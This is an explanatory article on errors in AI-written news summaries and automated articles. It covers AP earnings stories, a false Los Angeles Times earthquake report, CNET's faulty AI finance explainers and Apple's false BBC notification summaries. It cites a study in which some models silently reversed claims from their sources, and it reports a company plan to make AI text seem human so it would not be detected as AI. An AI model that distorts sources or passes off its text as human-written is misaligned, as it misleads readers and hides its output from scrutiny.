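# Errors in AI News Summaries and Automated Articles, and What They Show About Oversight

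## What are AI news summaries and automated articles, and where can an error be caught?

An AI news summary is a shortened version of one or more news items, written by a language model. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words are likely to come next. The summary may reach the reader as a phone notification, a headline, a list of key points above an article or a chatbot's answer. An automated article is a news or reference article written wholly or mostly by software. Since 2023, publishers and technology companies have shown readers a great deal of such text, and some of it has been badly wrong. Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*, keeps a running list of the mistakes for the trade publication Press Gazette, with cases from the Mississippi Free Press to the New York Times.

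Newsrooms were automating some of their writing long before that, without language models. In template automation, software puts figures from a database into sentences that people wrote in advance. This section covers it first because its failures show how much can go wrong even when software doesn't compose the sentences.

### Template automation

Columbia Journalism Review's *Guide to Automated Journalism* (2016) traces automated news writing to weather forecasting, where an early program ranked values such as wind speed and rainfall by importance and expressed them using about eighty stock phrases. Later systems work similarly. They collect data, such as a baseball box score, and run statistical tests to find what is unusual in it. They then rank the findings, arrange them by rules that journalists and engineers have agreed on, and pass the text to the content management system, the program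 a newsroom uses to publish.

The Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, began automating its stories on companies' quarterly earnings in July 2014. Analysts at Zacks Investment Research compiled the figures, and Wordsmith, a program from Automated Insights, turned them into stories. Nieman Reports' *Automation in the Newsroom* describes how AP editors had to replace a reporter's sense of a "big" miss of earnings forecasts with exact numerical ranges, which determined the wording and whether the miss went into the headline. In a story about FedEx, Wordsmith chose "falls short of" partly at random from a fixed vocabulary in which "misses" was more likely to come up, and it took the description "package delivery company" from a database.

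A person wrote every phrase in such a story, and every figure comes from a database. The software cannot invent a quotation, but it can still make errors if a rule is wrong. Early on, the rules often were wrong. Most of the first drafts that the investigative newsroom ProPublica received from a similar system had errors, usually data in the wrong part of the story. Editors marked up the drafts and developers changed the code. At the AP, editors read every automated story in the first live quarter, and after that most stories were published without an editor reading them. Philana Patterson, the editor in charge, said that by then almost all the remaining errors came from the data. She knew of only two published errors that came from the algorithm itself.

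In one well-known data error, the AP reported in July 2015 that Netflix had earned 6 cents a share against a forecast of 32 cents. Splinter's *Did a robot reporter screw up the AP's Netflix earnings story?* recounted the error the same day. Netflix had just split its stock, giving shareholders seven shares for each one they held, and the forecast dated from before the split. Adjusted for the split, the forecast was less than 5 cents, so Netflix had beaten it. The AP also reported that the share price had fallen 71 per cent since January, when after the same adjustment it had slightly more than doubled (29 per cent times seven is 203 per cent). The software calculated correctly, but its data feed had left out the split. Wordsmith had no rule to hold back a story with such an unusual number, and uncorrected copies stayed online at other outlets after the AP had fixed its own.

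How much this counts against the method is debatable. Lou Ferrara, then an AP managing editor, told the Columbia Journalism Review that automation had cut the share of earnings stories with errors from about 7 per cent to about 1 per cent. That is the agency's own figure, and Patterson declined to give Nieman Reports exact numbers. White announced for the AP in *Automated earnings stories multiply* that output also grew tenfold, from about 300 stories a quarter to more than 3,000. If these figures are right, each story became much less likely to contain an error, but the number of faulty stories probably rose, from about 21 a quarter to about 30.

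### One story from source to correction

Software produces an automated text from a source, a reviewer may check it, and the publisher releases it to readers and corrects it if it is wrong. A false earthquake report in the Los Angeles Times in 2017 went through the whole process, from source to correction, and at each stage somebody could have stopped it or limited the damage.

The source was the US Geological Survey (USGS), the federal agency that sends out earthquake alerts. On 21 June 2017, researchers at the California Institute of Technology were correcting the recorded location of a magnitude 6.8 earthquake that struck Santa Barbara in 1925. According to USGS's *Errata for Latest Earthquakes*, the notification software misread the year as 2025 and sent an alert at 4:49 p.m. In Route Fifty's *Automation error sends tremors through California* (2017), the Caltech seismologist Egill Hauksson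 explained that the researchers had entered the change correctly. The error came from scripts that used Unix time, which counts seconds from the start of 1970 and handled a date in 1925 badly.

The check at this point is whether the input is plausible and whether a second source agrees. The alert was dated eight years in the future, so a one-line rule against future dates would have caught it. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Twitter, newsrooms quiver over false alarm about massive Calif. quake* (2017) noted that the quake also never appeared on the USGS website. The year before, the Columbia Journalism Review's guide had proposed counting tweets as a test. The USGS had counted 56 tweets a minute containing the word "earthquake" during a real earthquake off Japan, but none for a set of false Californian alarms.

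The newspaper's program, Quakebot, then ran the alert's data through preset questions about magnitude, location and depth and produced a short post, as Columbia Journalism Review's *How an algorithm helped the LAT scoop Monday’s quake* (2014) describes. Testing before launch and rules that stop odd results can catch errors at this stage. Quakebot worked as designed, but its author, Ken Schwencke, had acknowledged to Slate (2014) that it sometimes wrote reports from false alerts.

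A reviewer can then catch an error by comparing the draft with something outside it. Quakebot's posts normally waited as drafts until a person pressed a button. But Business Insider's *How An LA Times Reporter Got An Algorithm To Write Articles* reported an exception: a post about a 6.0 earthquake in Los Angeles went live automatically, and only posts about smaller ones went to the copy desk. If something like that rule still applied in 2017, the most alarming reports were published before anyone read them. A reviewer might not have helped much. In May 2015, seismic waves from distant earthquakes near Alaska and Japan set off three false alerts in California, all below magnitude 6. A person had to approve each post, and the Times published all three. According to the guide, the editor trusted the algorithm and did not look for confirmation.

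The last check at publication is a hold, meaning a short delay or a second confirmation, for anything that would be a serious error if false. There was no hold on a false report of a massive earthquake in California in 2017. The story went up at 4:52 p.m. and a tweet went out with it, according to the Anchorage Daily News article *A massive earthquake was reported in California on Wednesday* (2017).

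Readers did better, because millions of people should have felt a quake of that size and nobody had. Most news gives readers no test that good. Some publishers now ask readers to do the checking. Rappler, a Philippine news site, puts an AI summary on its article about this false alarm, with a warning that the summary may have errors and advice to refer to the full text.

The Times retracted its story after 20 minutes. The USGS announced the mistake on Twitter quickly, but its correcting email took about an hour. At this last point, the correction needs to reach everyone who received the error. In 2015, duty seismologists had deleted those false earthquakes quickly, but a fault in the distribution software kept the deletion notices from the people who had received the alerts.

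### Why a language model can state what no source says

A language model changes the second step of that path. To summarise an article, the software first puts together a prompt, which is the article's text plus an instruction such as "summarise this in one sentence". It splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model then computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next:

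P(next token | instruction, article, summary so far)

The software picks a likely token, adds it to the summary and repeats until the model produces an end marker. The article makes faithful words more probable, often overwhelmingly so. But the probabilities also reflect what the model learned in training, and the formula does not require the next word to be true or supported by the article. No step compares the finished sentence with the source unless somebody adds a separate check. A generated statement or quotation that no source supports is called a fabrication or, more commonly, a hallucination.

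The risk of error depends partly on the kind of summary. An extractive summary copies the most important sentences from the source, while an abstractive one rewrites them. Nearly all notifications of a dozen words are abstractive. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey of the research, rates abstractive summaries as more prone to false statements because rewording can add content that isn't in the source.

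Models also tend to answer questions that a careful person would leave blank. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), researchers asked a model for the birthday of one of the paper's authors and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Giving a model a source text reduces the problem but does not remove it. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites earlier evidence that models may rely on whether a statement appeared in their training data rather than on the passage they were given.

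Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured that pull in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*. They wrote 940 pairs of short documents, each presenting a claim as the finding of a large study. The documents in each pair were identical except that one claim agreed with what models generally treat as true and the other contradicted it. Twenty-two model versions summarised both documents, and another language model judged whether each summary reported the claim as written or openly flagged a disagreement. Every model that had been trained for acceptable behaviour scored lower on the contradicting documents, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points.

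Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the widest gap, but on documents about sensitive subjects such as health misinformation and social bias, it usually failed by refusing, which any editor would notice. One version of Tulu-3, an open model, reversed the claim without any indication in 46.9 per cent of its summaries of such documents. These documents were deliberately provocative, unlike a report of a council meeting. Where models held no firm beliefs, such as on political or moral questions, at least 86.6 per cent of their summaries were faithful when the prompt simply asked for a summary. Still, news is largely about what has changed, so newsrooms routinely handle true stories that contradict what a model learned before its training ended.

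### Kinds of error

Five kinds of error recur in the incidents since 2023. The table's examples of the profits, the minister and the trial are invented. The other two come from heise online's article *European Broadcasting Union*, about a test in which broadcasters asked AI assistants questions about the news.

| Kind of error | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic | The figures are right and the calculation is wrong | Profit goes from $40 million to $50 million, and the text calls it a 20 per cent rise (it is 25) |
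| Fabricated quotation | Quotation marks around words that nobody said | A minister declines to comment, and the summary has her "deeply troubled" |
| Merged people or events | Details of two people or events end up attached to one | A witness and a defendant share a surname, and the summary convicts the witness |
| Wrong attribution | A claim credited to a source that did not make it | Perplexity credited the German news programme Tagesschau with calling Viktor Orbán's rule authoritarian, which the cited page did not do |
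| Outdated fact | Something that was true once and no longer is | In May 2025 assistants including ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope; he had died in April |

These errors call for different checks. A program can redo a calculation or search the source for the exact words of a quotation. It is harder to catch a summary that combines different people into one, because the names and details may all appear in the article, and somebody has to read it to see that they belong to different people. To catch a wrong attribution, someone has to open the cited page. Catching an outdated fact may require knowledge from outside the source.

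People make some of these mistakes too. An earlier version of the Reuters Institute's *AI and the Future of News 2026* (2026), an account of a conference on AI in journalism, attributed one speaker's quotation to another, according to an editor's note.

### Who is in a position to check

Whether anyone makes these checks depends largely on who controls each step. In the simplest arrangement, a publisher uses a tool on its own material. The Guardian began doing this in March 2026 on its topic pages, where a model picks out storylines from the paper's articles and writes short titles for them. Trattner (2026) reports in *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* that a Norwegian newsroom uses AI on more than 200 stories a day and has a person check every one. CNET, the American technology site, was also using its own tool when it published faulty finance articles.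 Such a publisher has the source and the draft and decides whether to publish, so it can make every check, though checking takes staff time.

A publisher may instead buy text from a content supplier, a company that sells finished articles or supplements. The Los Angeles Times and CNBC ran the AP's Netflix story, and neither had set the rules or handled the data behind it. A buyer can still read the text before publishing it, but can judge how it was produced only from what the supplier discloses. The AP disclosed this in a line at the end of each story that named the software and the source of the figures.

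A publisher has the least control when a platform (a company that displays other organisations' news on its own devices, apps or search pages) rewrites its news for users. Apple did this when iPhones showed false headlines under the BBC's name. AI assistants do it whenever somebody asks them about the news. The EBU (2025), the association of public broadcasters behind the test of assistants, cites a survey in which 15 per cent of online news consumers under 25 got news this way. The publisher whose name appears never receives a draft and cannot withdraw the text. It may not even be able to find the text, because the answers are always changing, as Chris Moran of the Guardian pointed out at the Reuters Institute's conference when explaining why the paper had not built its own public chatbot.

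## How did wrong finance articles get past CNET's editors?

CNET's parent company had built the tool, and CNET's own editors worked on every draft. Yet in about two months the site published dozens of finance articles that it later corrected, including at least one that was wrong about how interest works.

### A test that few people knew about

Red Ventures, a private-equity-backed marketing company, bought CNET in 2020. On 11 November 2022, the site's personal-finance team, CNET Money, published "What Is a Credit Card Charge-Off?" Engadget's *CNET's new guidelines for AI journalism met with union pushback* (2023) identifies it as the first of the AI-drafted articles. Dozens of short explainers followed on questions people type into search engines, such as whether you can buy a gift card with a credit card.

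The byline was "CNET Money Staff", and readers had to hover over or click on it to learn that software had produced the text. One employee told The Verge that other Red Ventures sites had already published several AI-written articles when CNET informed its staff about the tool that autumn. Other employees said they sometimes couldn't tell which articles on their own site came from software.

The Washington Post's *A news site used AI to write articles* (2023) recounts that a marketing executive, Gael Breton, pointed out the labels on Twitter in January 2023. The technology site Futurism also reported on the practice. CNET dropped the word "Staff" from the byline and moved the disclosure to where readers could see it. Its editor-in-chief, Connie Guglielmo, then defended the test in *CNET Is Experimenting With an AI Assist. Here's Why* (2023). She wrote that CNET wanted to see whether the software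 could help busy reporters and editors and give them more time for deeply researched work. She also promised that an editor "with topical expertise" reviewed, fact-checked and edited every article before publication. One of the two articles she named as examples was "What Is Compound Interest?"

### Five corrections to one explainer

Futurism's *CNET's Article-Writing AI Is Already Publishing Very Dumb Errors* (2023) listed three mistakes in that article, and CNET's staff found another when they reread it.

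Compound interest is interest on earlier interest as well as on the original deposit. The balance after t years is

A = P(1 + r/n)^(nt)

where P is the deposit, r is the yearly interest rate as a decimal and n is the number of times a year that the bank adds interest. The saver's earnings are the balance minus the deposit, A − P.

The article's example was a deposit of $10,000 at 3 per cent, compounding once a year. After one year the balance is $10,300, so the saver has earned $300. The article gave the earnings as $10,300, more than 34 times the correct figure. Michael Dowling, a finance professor in Dublin, told Futurism that it was "simply not correct, or common practice" to count the deposit as earnings. The article made the same mistake in its next example, where the same deposit compounded daily and the correct earnings were $304.53.

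The article's formula also had a problem that neither Futurism nor CNET's correction mentioned. As Futurism reproduced it, the exponent had no brackets. Anyone following the usual order of operations would raise the first part to the number of compoundings in a year, then multiply the result by the number of years. This makes no difference for a single year, but over ten years the $10,000 would appear to grow to $103,000 instead of about $13,439.

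The article also explained loans wrongly. According to the article, a borrower with a $25,000 car loan at 4 per cent would pay "a flat $1,000 in interest per year". That would be right only if the borrower repaid none of the loan until the end. On an ordinary car loan, each monthly payment covers the interest on the remaining balance and repays some of the loan, so the interest shrinks over time. With payments of about $460 a month over five years, the term in CNET's correction, the interest falls from about $916 in the first year to $118 in the last. The total is about $2,625, roughly half the $5,000 that the flat figure implies. A reader who believed the article would also have missed that paying a loan off early saves interest.

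Another mistake was about certificates of deposit (CDs), savings products that tie up money for a fixed period. According to the article, a one-year CD compounds only once, when it matures. Futurism quickly found one from Chase that compounds daily and one from Capital One that compounds monthly.

The mistake CNET's staff found involved two ways of quoting a savings rate. The annual percentage yield (APY) includes the effect of compounding, unlike the annual percentage rate (APR). The article advised that an account with a slightly lower APR might beat one with a slightly higher APY if it compounded more often. Because an APY already includes compounding, the article was comparing two different measures. The advice would be sound for comparing two APRs, since 2.98 per cent compounded daily pays slightly more than 3 per cent compounded once a year.

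On 16 January CNET corrected all of this in a note that VICE printed in full. The note has five items because CNET counted the repeated earnings error separately. CNET also put a notice on nearly all its other AI-drafted articles to tell readers it was reviewing them for accuracy.

### The pause and the audit

Four days later, CNET's leaders told staff on a call that they were pausing AI-written articles "for now" on CNET and two sister sites, Bankrate and CreditCards.com. Sato's *CNET pauses publishing AI-written stories after disclosure controversy* quotes Guglielmo on the lack of an announcement: "We didn't do it in secret. We did it quietly."

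Futurism's *CNET's AI Journalist Appears to Have Committed Extensive Plagiarism* (2023) then raised a different problem by comparing passages from CNET's articles with older ones from other sites. Forbes Advisor, a competitor, had written that overdraft fees "need not be the norm" and that "several tools" could help avoid them. In CNET's version, under almost the same heading, the fees "don't have to be a common consequence" and there were "a few steps" to take. Jeff Schatten, a professor at Washington and Lee University who studies misconduct involving AI, said the examples "clearly" amounted to plagiarism.

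Some of these examples are weaker evidence of copying than others. There are few ways to define overdraft protection, and two sites could easily come up with the headline "Can You Buy a Gift Card With a Credit Card?" independently. A passage that follows another article's heading and sentences step by step is harder to explain as coincidence. CNET more or less conceded the point when it told readers in some later correction notes that it had replaced "phrases that were not entirely original".

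On 25 January CNET published the results of what it called a full audit by the CNET Money editorial team. In the statement, Guglielmo put the number of AI-drafted articles at 77 but didn't say how many corrections were made, and described the corrections only loosely.

| Kind of problem | How many articles, in CNET's words | What CNET described |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial | "a small number" | No definition |
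| Minor | "several stories" | Incomplete company names, transposed numbers, vague language |
| Unoriginal phrasing | "a handful of stories" | Sentences or parts of sentences that closely resembled the original |

The Verge's *CNET found errors in more than half of its AI-written stories* supplied the missing total of corrected articles, which was 41 of the 77, or 53 per cent. The descriptions "a small number", "several" and "a handful" are hard to reconcile with 41, and CNET never published a breakdown that would resolve the discrepancy.

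The 53 per cent is the share of articles that CNET corrected for any reason, including copied phrasing and vague wording, so the share with a factual error must be lower if some articles had only those faults. But the team that audited the articles had also published them, and it may have missed some errors a second time. CNET was also generous in calling transposed digits a minor problem, since in a finance article they could turn a rate of 4.5 per cent into 5.4.

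The audit shows that review failed often, but it can't show whether the AI-drafted articles were worse than CNET's other explainers, because there is no comparison with articles written by people. CNET said the 77 articles it audited were about 1 per cent of what it published in the period, which implies a total of around 7,700. The audit did not cover the rest. The AP's estimate that about 1 per cent of its automated earnings stories had errors isn't comparable, because it did not come from a similar audit.

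### Why the editors missed the errors

Hany Farid, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told The Washington Post that if editors had really checked the articles thoroughly, "this is primarily an editorial failure". That seems right, but it doesn't explain how the failure happened. The main reporting on the case includes no account from an editor who worked on the articles, so the explanations below rest on indirect evidence.

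According to CNET, editors generated an outline, the tool produced a draft, and editors then expanded and edited it. When a reporter writes an explainer, the editor is the second person to think about whether it is true, but here the editor was the first and had also helped to write it. CNET's description doesn't mention anyone reviewing the finished article who hadn't worked on it.

Gizmodo's *CNET Is Reviewing the Accuracy of All Its AI-Written Articles* (2023) also argued that editors can usually assume a writer has tried to get the facts right, so they can save their closest reading for the parts that look doubtful. With a language model, they can't assume this and have to question every phrase.

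A popular explanation, that the editors didn't do the sums, fits the car loan error but not the others. Anyone who had put the loan figures into a calculator would have seen the interest fall from year to year. In the most famous error, the $10,300 was correct and the verb "earn" was wrong, so checking the number against the formula would not have exposed the mistake. Recalculation would not have exposed the claim about CDs either, because somebody had to check it against a bank's terms. To catch the APR mistake, an editor had to know the definitions and read closely enough to apply them.

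An editor with the promised "topical expertise" should know all of this. Either some of the editors lacked that expertise, or they didn't use it.

Farid suspected the second, and wondered whether the "seemingly authoritative AI voice" had led editors to lower their guard. Futurism compared the editors to safety drivers in self-driving cars, who tend to lose focus when the car does nearly all the work. Neither had interviewed the editors, but research on automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough) makes their guesses reasonable. The errors also fit this explanation, because none of them looks odd on the page. A tired person might read "you'll earn $10,300 at the end of the first year" and supply the right meaning without noticing that "earn" is the wrong word.

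There is also some evidence that the tool didn't show editors its sources. Harrison Dupré reported in *CNET's Owner Preparing to Restart Publishing AI-Generated Content* that, in leaked audio of a late February 2023 meeting, Red Ventures managers described planned improvements to the tool, including adding source addresses to the generated text. If this was new, editors had been getting drafts with no indication of where a claim came from. They would have had to research each statement from scratch, which takes about as long as writing the article. Missing sources would also have made copied phrasing hard to spot without the plagiarism checker, and CNET admitted that in some cases the editor hadn't used the checker properly or it had failed to catch the match.

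CNET published 77 short AI-drafted articles in about two months, or eight or nine a week. That isn't much for a site that published thousands of pieces a month, so volume is a weaker explanation than it first appears. But Gizmodo counted as many as 12 in a single day, and CNET hasn't disclosed how many editors shared the work. The Verge's sources described several rounds of layoffs in 2022 that had reached the copy team, among others, though it is unknown whether any of the people laid off would have read the AI-drafted articles.

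The editing time each article needed probably mattered more than the number of articles. The Verge's *CNET pushed reporters to be more favorable to advertisers, staffers say* described a company meeting in October 2022, a month before the first of these articles appeared on CNET. Red Ventures had been testing the tool internally and had found that it was always faster than a human writer, but that its drafts took much longer to edit than a staff member's. The tests had also turned up plausible but false sentences and language copied from other sources, the same faults that later embarrassed the company.

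Executives went ahead anyway. An anonymous source who was in the room told The Verge that the executives knew the tool "plagiarized and hallucinated". The source also said that the developers had been working to reduce the plagiarism, so the company hadn't simply ignored it. Red Ventures did not answer The Verge's questions. If the account is accurate, it matters more than outsiders' guesses about what the editors were thinking. The tool saved time on writing but added some editing time, so it was worth using only if the editing stayed short.

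### What Red Ventures wanted from the articles

The company had reasons to want it short. Red Ventures publishes pages that rank highly in Google searches by people who may be about to buy something, and it earns a fee when a reader follows a link and signs up. The Verge cited estimates of $250 to $900 for each new credit card customer. At those rates, one sign-up can pay for an explainer about overdraft fees, and the company makes more profit on each article if it costs less to produce.

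In *Leaked Messages Show How CNET's Parent Company Really Sees AI-Generated Content*, Christian quotes Kevin Hughes, who ran AI content for the company's education sites, boasting that such articles could cost "less than a penny for 750 words". An hour of an editor's time costs thousands of times as much, so checking accounts for nearly all the expense of such an article, which creates an obvious temptation to check less. Christian also reports that, after the exposure, the company's director of search optimisation worried that Google might penalise its sites and compared disclosing AI content to "telling the IRS you have a cash-only business".

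The business model explains well why CNET chose these subjects, used the tool and kept a low profile, but it is less useful for explaining why an editor passed a particular sentence. No published evidence shows that anybody told CNET's editors to hurry or to skip checks on these articles. Plenty of other publishers rely on search traffic and affiliate links (The Verge acknowledged that it earns such commissions), and this alone doesn't make half their explainers wrong. The commercial pressure is best seen as the reason nobody slowed the process down after the October tests. The errors then got through because of the editors' lapses.

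### Guglielmo's defence

Guglielmo's case for the test was better than the headlines suggested. The test was small, and each article named the editor who had worked on it. When the errors came to light, CNET reviewed the whole set, not just the article Futurism had picked, and left the articles up with notes explaining its changes instead of deleting them. In her statement, Guglielmo accepted that the criticism of the compound interest article was right.

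Guglielmo was also right that some of the coverage confused template software with the AI that wrote the articles. Red Ventures had used Wordsmith, the AP's old template software, to update daily mortgage-rate stories for at least a year and a half, according to a former employee who spoke to The Verge. On the staff call, she objected to people treating this as part of the same affair and pointed out that Bloomberg and The Wall Street Journal had long inserted numbers into stories automatically. Template software has its own failures, but it doesn't write new explanations of how loans work.

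Her argument that "AI engines, like humans, make mistakes" is less convincing, because CNET had offered human review as the reason to trust the articles. If people and software both make mistakes, a publisher needs a process in which one catches the other's, and CNET's editors had let the software's errors reach readers. The first defence also came too early, since Guglielmo vouched for the fact-checking before CNET had audited any of it. The article she held up as an example needed five corrections within days.

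### What changed at CNET

The plans from the February meeting suggest what Red Ventures thought had gone wrong. According to Harrison Dupré, the company had replaced its plagiarism checker and was setting up an "expert review board" to fact-check every AI-drafted article. Lance Davis, the vice president in charge of this content, would read each one last, so two more checks would have followed the editor's. Davis also said that experts had by then reviewed most of Bankrate's AI articles, "but not all of them". The company also planned to score how human the text seemed, not to improve accuracy but to keep it from getting "tagged as being AI content".

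On 2 March CNET laid off around a dozen people, about a tenth of its listed staff. Guglielmo stepped down as editor and became senior vice president of AI content strategy. Sato's *CNET is doing big layoffs* reported both events and noted how soon they came after the AI stories, but gave no evidence that the errors caused either. A Red Ventures executive told staff that the company needed to simplify its operations and focus on subjects where it had authority.

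In its written policy of June 2023, CNET (2023) named the tool RAMP, for Responsible AI Machine Partner, and promised not to publish stories written entirely by AI. It said it never had, which is defensible because editors had added to the drafts. Text from the tool would carry a disclosure in a second byline at the top. The policy still allowed AI-generated passages if an editor checked them, so it did not rule out the method that had failed. CNET's unionising staff objected, and according to Engadget they asked for a regular role in testing the tool and the right to take their names off its output. CNET also had staff writers rewrite the old articles under their own names, with a note that an earlier version had used AI.

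CNET used RAMP quite differently for a published guide to internet providers in Bismarck, North Dakota, than for the finance explainers. The tool drew speeds and prices from a company database, and a staff writer checked the draft and added to it. An editor can compare such a draft with the database line by line. When CNET updated the policy in July 2024, it was "not actively publishing new RAMP-bylined work".

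CNET's reputation suffered later, when Wikipedia's volunteer editors lowered its rating in early 2024. They rate news outlets to decide which ones articles may rely on. One editor, quoted by Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* (2024), complained that CNET had "claimed it was all edited and vetted by people". The AI articles were not the only problem. Techdirt's *Wikipedia Wisely Downgrades CNET Reliability Score After Lazy AI Screw Ups* traced the site's credibility problems back about a decade, to a dispute over an award for a Dish Network product, and argued that they had grown worse under Red Ventures.

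## How did false headlines appear under the BBC's name on iPhones?

In December 2024, software on individual iPhones wrote false headlines that appeared under the BBC's name. Nobody at the BBC or Apple read them before they appeared, and the phone's owner was usually the first person to see one. At CNET, by contrast, an editor had worked on each faulty article before readers saw it.

### How several alerts became one line

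The headlines came from Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features that Apple released in the United States in late October 2024. Apple launched them in the UK on 11 December, according to Silicon UK's *Journalism Group Calls On Apple To Remove AI Feature*. The features worked only on newer devices, which for iPhones meant the 15 Pro models and the 16 range.

The BBC sends headlines as alerts to people who have its app. If someone leaves several alerts unopened, the phone stacks them. A language model on the phone then summarizes their text in one line, with a few words for each alert, separated by semicolons. The phone shows that line on top of the stack, beside the app's logo. At first, a small icon was the only sign that the text was a summary. Users could tap the stack to see the original alerts, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple Intelligence botched a notification summary about Luigi Mangione*.

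The software developer Willison (2024) understood the model to be one of Apple's own with 3 billion parameters, the numbers that a model adjusts during training. *Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models* (2025), a technical report from Apple, describes an on-device model of about that size. It is much smaller than the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Because it runs on the phone, the text of private messages, which the same feature summarises, never has to leave the device. But this also left Apple without a central stream of summaries to check.

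Apple's support page gives a busy group chat as an example use of the feature. Forty messages about where to have dinner contain a lot of repetition, most of which a summary can safely drop, but a news alert contains almost none. The designer Mantia (2025), in *AI Summaries*, objected that a headline is already a shortened article, so shortening it again removes context that the publisher thought necessary. The model couldn't recover that context because it received only the alert, not the article. heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* calls this the basic problem with the feature.

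### One false claim out of three

The summary that led the BBC to complain covered three alerts. The first item was "Luigi Mangione shoots himself", but Mangione, the suspect in the killing of Brian Thompson, chief executive of the American insurer UnitedHealthcare, had not shot himself. The second item was about a Syrian mother who hoped that Bashar al-Assad would be punished, and the third was about a police raid on the office of South Korea's president. Both were accurate, according to BBC News' *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*.

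The BBC did not share the wording of its original alert about Mangione, so outsiders can't tell exactly where the summary went wrong. A reasonable guess is that the alert mentioned both Mangione and the shooting, and that the model left out the victim when it cut the sentence to four words.

The accurate items made the false one easier to believe, because a reader who already knew about the raid in Seoul would have seen that the summary got that right. And unlike Californians reading the false earthquake report, someone in Leeds could not know first-hand what had happened to a prisoner in Pennsylvania. They could tap the stack and read the original, but the feature was meant to save people from having to do that.

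### The other false headlines

Three weeks before the Mangione summary, Ken Schwencke, who wrote Quakebot and had since moved to ProPublica, posted a screenshot of a false summary of New York Times alerts. The BBC could not verify the screenshot, and the Times declined to comment. BBC News' *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final* then reported that summaries of the BBC's own alerts had contained two more errors on a single day in January.

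| Date | App | What the summary said | What had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 November 2024 | The New York Times | "Netanyahu arrested" | The International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest |
| 3 January 2025 | BBC News | "Luke Littler won PDC World Championship" | Littler, a darts player, had won his semi-final, and the final was that evening |
| 3 January 2025 | BBC Sport | "Brazilian tennis player, Rafael Nadal, comes out as gay" | The BBC had a story about Joao Lucas Reis da Silva, a gay Brazilian player; Nadal is Spanish |

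In the Netanyahu and Littler cases, the summaries named the right person and subject but got the stage of events wrong. News depends heavily on words like "warrant", "charged" or "nominated" to mark these stages, and they are easy to lose when a headline is cut to a few words. Littler won the final that evening, so the headline about him was false for only a few hours.

The summary that misidentified Nadal was correct that Littler was facing Michael van Gerwen in the darts final. The software could therefore get the darts story right on one phone and wrong on another, depending on the alerts it received, so a tester who tried the story once might have seen no error.

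The Nadal error merged two people. The BBC's report doesn't include the alert's wording, but if the alert didn't mention Nadal, the model must have supplied his name from its training, which would make this a fabrication as well.

In mid-January, a false summary also appeared under The Washington Post's name. *Apple to Reportedly Take Another Stab at Mixing AI and News* (Pearl, 2026) reports that it said Pete Hegseth had lost his job and the Senate had confirmed Pam Bondi and Marco Rubio, none of which had happened. The next day, another summary said the Senate had confirmed Rubio's replacement as a senator, although the governor of Florida fills that vacancy.

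These cases became known because people posted screenshots, so they can't show how often the summaries were wrong. Users could report a bad summary from their iPhones, but Apple didn't disclose how many did.

### Why the BBC could neither preview nor correct a summary

Each phone generated its own summaries, based on the alerts its user had left unopened. If an app sends ten alerts in a day, the unopened ones can form 1,013 different groups of two or more (2^10 − 10 − 1). BBC Sport's users also choose which sports to follow, which adds more combinations. Editors could not read every possible summary in advance, and the BBC received no copies of the ones that phones displayed.

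Correcting the error was no easier. The BBC had no article of its own to correct and didn't know which phones had shown the false headline. It could have sent everyone a new alert saying that Mangione hadn't shot himself, but most recipients would never have seen the false claim, and their phones might have summarised the new alert too. Publishers face a similar problem with Google's AI-written headlines.

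Publishers had gained little control over the summaries by July 2026. In *Apple Intelligence finally got smart*, written for the notification software company Courier, Lane (2026) reports that Apple gives app developers no way to opt out of the summaries or steer them. Developers control only the wording of their alerts, so Lane advises them to put the main point first and make each alert understandable without the others. This is sensible advice for vague alerts such as "You won't believe what just happened". It would have helped the New York Times less, because an alert saying that a court has issued an arrest warrant is hard to make plainer.

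Apple could have let publishers attach a short version to each alert and had the phone join those versions together without rewriting them. For ten alerts, an editor would have to approve ten short texts instead of 1,013 possible combinations. The phone could no longer merge related alerts into one smooth sentence, but that would be a small loss for unrelated news stories.

### From complaint to suspension

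The BBC complained within days of the British launch, and Apple declined to comment. On 18 December, Reporters Without Borders (RSF), a press freedom group, called on Apple to remove the feature. Vincent Berthier, head of its technology and journalism desk, said that "facts can't be decided by a roll of the dice".

This goes too far as an argument against the technology. A language model chooses its words by probability, but a process that involves chance can still have a very low error rate, and people who write headlines also make mistakes. RSF later wanted the feature to stay off until there was "zero risk" of an inaccurate headline, a standard that no newsroom meets. 9to5Mac's *Call to ban Apple Intelligence summary feature after Luigi Mangione error* also described the group's first statement as vague, because it could have applied to this one feature or to all generative AI.

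Berthier's better argument, in the same statement, was that false text under a news outlet's name damages the outlet's credibility. This holds even if errors are rare. The BBC shared in the harm from each mistake, although it had no say in how many mistakes were acceptable.

After the Littler and Nadal errors, the BBC said Apple had to fix the problem urgently. Apple first replied publicly on 6 January, more than three weeks after the complaint. 9to5Mac's *Apple promises software update to address Apple Intelligence notification summary complaints* quotes Apple's statement in full. Apple said the features were in beta, meaning still in testing, and that it was continuously improving them. The only specific change it promised was an update to "further clarify" when a text was a summary.

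Apple's first reply did not satisfy its critics. The National Union of Journalists in the UK also demanded that Apple remove the feature, according to Mediaite's *Apple Suspends AI News Alerts After False BBC Story*. On 16 January, ten days after that reply, Apple suspended summaries for news and entertainment apps in a test version of iOS 18.3, the iPhone's operating system. BBC News' *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* called the suspension a rare U-turn for a company that often doesn't respond to criticism.

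Apple brought back news summaries on 22 July 2025 in a test version of iOS 26, as MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025) reported. Apple released the public version in September, eight months after suspending the summaries.

### What each change could fix

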